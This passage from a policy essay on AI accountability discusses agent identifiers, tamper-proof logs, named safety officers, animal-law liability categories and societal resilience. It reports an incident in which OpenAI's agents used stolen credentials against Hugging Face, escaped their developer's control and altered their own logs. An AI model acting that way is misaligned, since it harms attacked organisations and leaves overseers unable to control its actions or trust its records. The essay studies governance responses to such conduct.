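
The most dangerous agents would not carry identifiers. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, and criminals running a downloaded model would leave the identifier off. A similar American rule requires most drones to broadcast an identity while flying, and it mostly helps with careless hobbyists. Identifiers could still help indirectly. If nearly all legitimate agents carried one, a bank could refuse to deal with agents that did not. But this would also shut out people with good reasons for anonymity, such as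 a journalist whose agent collects a company's public documents.

Once investigators know whose agent it was, they need to find out what happened. A useful record would contain the agent's instructions, model version and permissions, each action it took, and each approval a human gave. In the boiler case, investigators could use it to check whether the landlord had agreed to a search of the network or the agent had never asked. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and many agents will fall outside them.

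Investigators could not properly explain the loss of Air France Flight 447 until searchers recovered its flight recorders from the Atlantic floor two years later. In the United States, lawyers cannot use the safety board's finding of probable cause in a suit for damages, and the board may not release cockpit audio recordings to the public. Pilots and airlines therefore have less reason to hide things from investigators. A similar rule for AI could make developers more candid, as long as victims could still obtain the underlying records. If the rule also kept those records from victims, it would close a verification gap but widen an attribution gap.

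Agents' records are harder to trust than a flight recorder's, because an agent may be able to alter them, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Another system should therefore keep the log, and the agent should have no way to write to it. The volume of records is also a problem, and an agent's written reasoning may not show what actually caused its actions. Investigators would also be reading patients' files and private emails, so the law would have to limit who could open a record and how long a company could keep it.

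### Putting one person in charge

A law could require each developer to name a senior officer who answers for safety. This would help when one team in a company assumes that another is handling a warning. If the law had required OpenAI to name one person with the authority to stop its test, the staff who handled the alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack would at least have known whom to contact.

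British banking has the most developed system for holding individual senior managers responsible. Since 2016 banks have had to give the regulators a map of which senior manager is responsible for what, and the regulators approve the people in the most important posts. They can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that a key supplier was ready. A similar failure could happen at a hospital if an executive launched an AI agent without checking its supplier.

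Cases like Abarca's are rare, so it is hard to know how much the rules changed behaviour. The rules also depend on a regulator that approves managers and can inspect banks, and American AI companies have no such regulator. Without one, a company could appoint an officer with an impressive title and no power, who would take the blame like the clerk approving 600 requests a shift. The law can guard against this by requiring that the officer be able to stop a test or a release, and by punishing only a failure to take reasonable steps. If the chief executive overruled the officer's request for a pause, the officer would then have a defence, and investigators would know to examine the chief executive's decision next.

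A drawback of personal penalties is that an officer who can be fined for approving a model, but faces no penalty for delaying it, will tend to delay. Delay may be welcome when a model can attack hospitals, but it also holds back models that would help doctors.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. They borrow the categories from medieval English law on animals, according to Farrar.

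Low-risk systems with a clear owner, like New York's MyCity chatbot, count as ordinary dogs, and their owners must compensate for any harm they cause. Dangerous systems with a clear owner, such as software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, are "pit bulls". The law should require closer supervision of them, and their owners can be liable. Foxes are low-risk systems that nobody really owns, such as an open model that thousands of programmers have copied and changed. The law would mostly tolerate them, as medieval villagers mostly tolerated foxes, unless someone had released a malicious model or been extremely careless. Wolves, which people in the Middle Ages set out to eliminate, are dangerous systems with no owner. The Harvard group imagines agents that earn their own money and create further agents.

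One proposal would let a victim recover damages from whoever kept a dangerous AI agent, without an inquiry into the agent's intentions. It is meant to close the attribution gap, and it would be fairly easy to adopt because it builds on rules that courts already know. California, for instance, makes a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

The Hugging Face attack fits the pit bull scenario better than the wolf scenario, which is how Farrar presents it. OpenAI owned the agents, ran them on its own systems and found out within days that they were responsible, though they had escaped its control. The difference matters because, under an old property rule, a captured wild animal that escapes and regains its freedom no longer belongs to anyone. If AI law copied that rule, a developer could end its responsibility by losing control of its agents. The law should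 not reward that, so ownership would have to continue after an escape.

Sorting systems into risk classes would also cause arguments, because the same model poses little risk when it answers questions about cheese and much more when it can open a hospital's records. The classification should therefore cover the model together with its tools and its task, and should be redone when these change. Someone would have to choose the class, and a developer would always prefer a lower-risk one.

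Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into these governance structures. GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks, so an unsupervised copy without safeguards looks more like a serious danger than a nuisance. Eliminating such copies could be harder than ridding England of wolves, which took centuries, because a model can copy itself onto another computer.

### Preparing for the harm that gets through

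Rules for developers do little about a criminal with a downloaded model, a gap that resilience could help close. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on new capabilities. They urge governments to reform their institutions.

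Resilience means that a hospital keeps offline backups and can treat patients for a week without its network, or that a water company can run its pumps by hand. Thousands of organisations would each have to decide on these measures, with public agencies setting standards and paying for some of them. Resilience would close none of the four gaps, but fewer people would get hurt, whichever country the model came from and whether or not anybody could prove carelessness. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intruders and shut them out before it knew whose agents they were.

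The central question is how far institutions can keep up. Kapoor and his colleagues argue convincingly that the benefits of AI arrive slowly, because a hospital has to retrain staff and redesign its work before a new tool helps anyone. Attackers can use AI without waiting for an institution to change. Kapoor and his colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Success at hacking is quite easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or does not, so the abilities that hospitals have most reason to fear may improve especially fast. Finding and fixing flaws is also fairly easy to check, which helps defenders.

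A security fix protects an organisation only once it is installed. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw two months earlier, and auditors later found that basic security measures could have protected every affected organisation. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones in hacking, so a two-month delay in installing fixes could use up much of the warning time.

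Replacing rules for developers with resilience would also be unfair, because hospitals and taxpayers would pay to defend themselves against risks that AI companies profit from. A levy on the largest developers could fund some of the defences. The two approaches are also easy to combine. Anthropic (2026) does so in its June framework, which sets out duties for developers and calls for public and private investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Aviation regulators have long done the same, certifying aircraft and also requiring enough exits and crew to get everybody off within 90 seconds if one catches fire.
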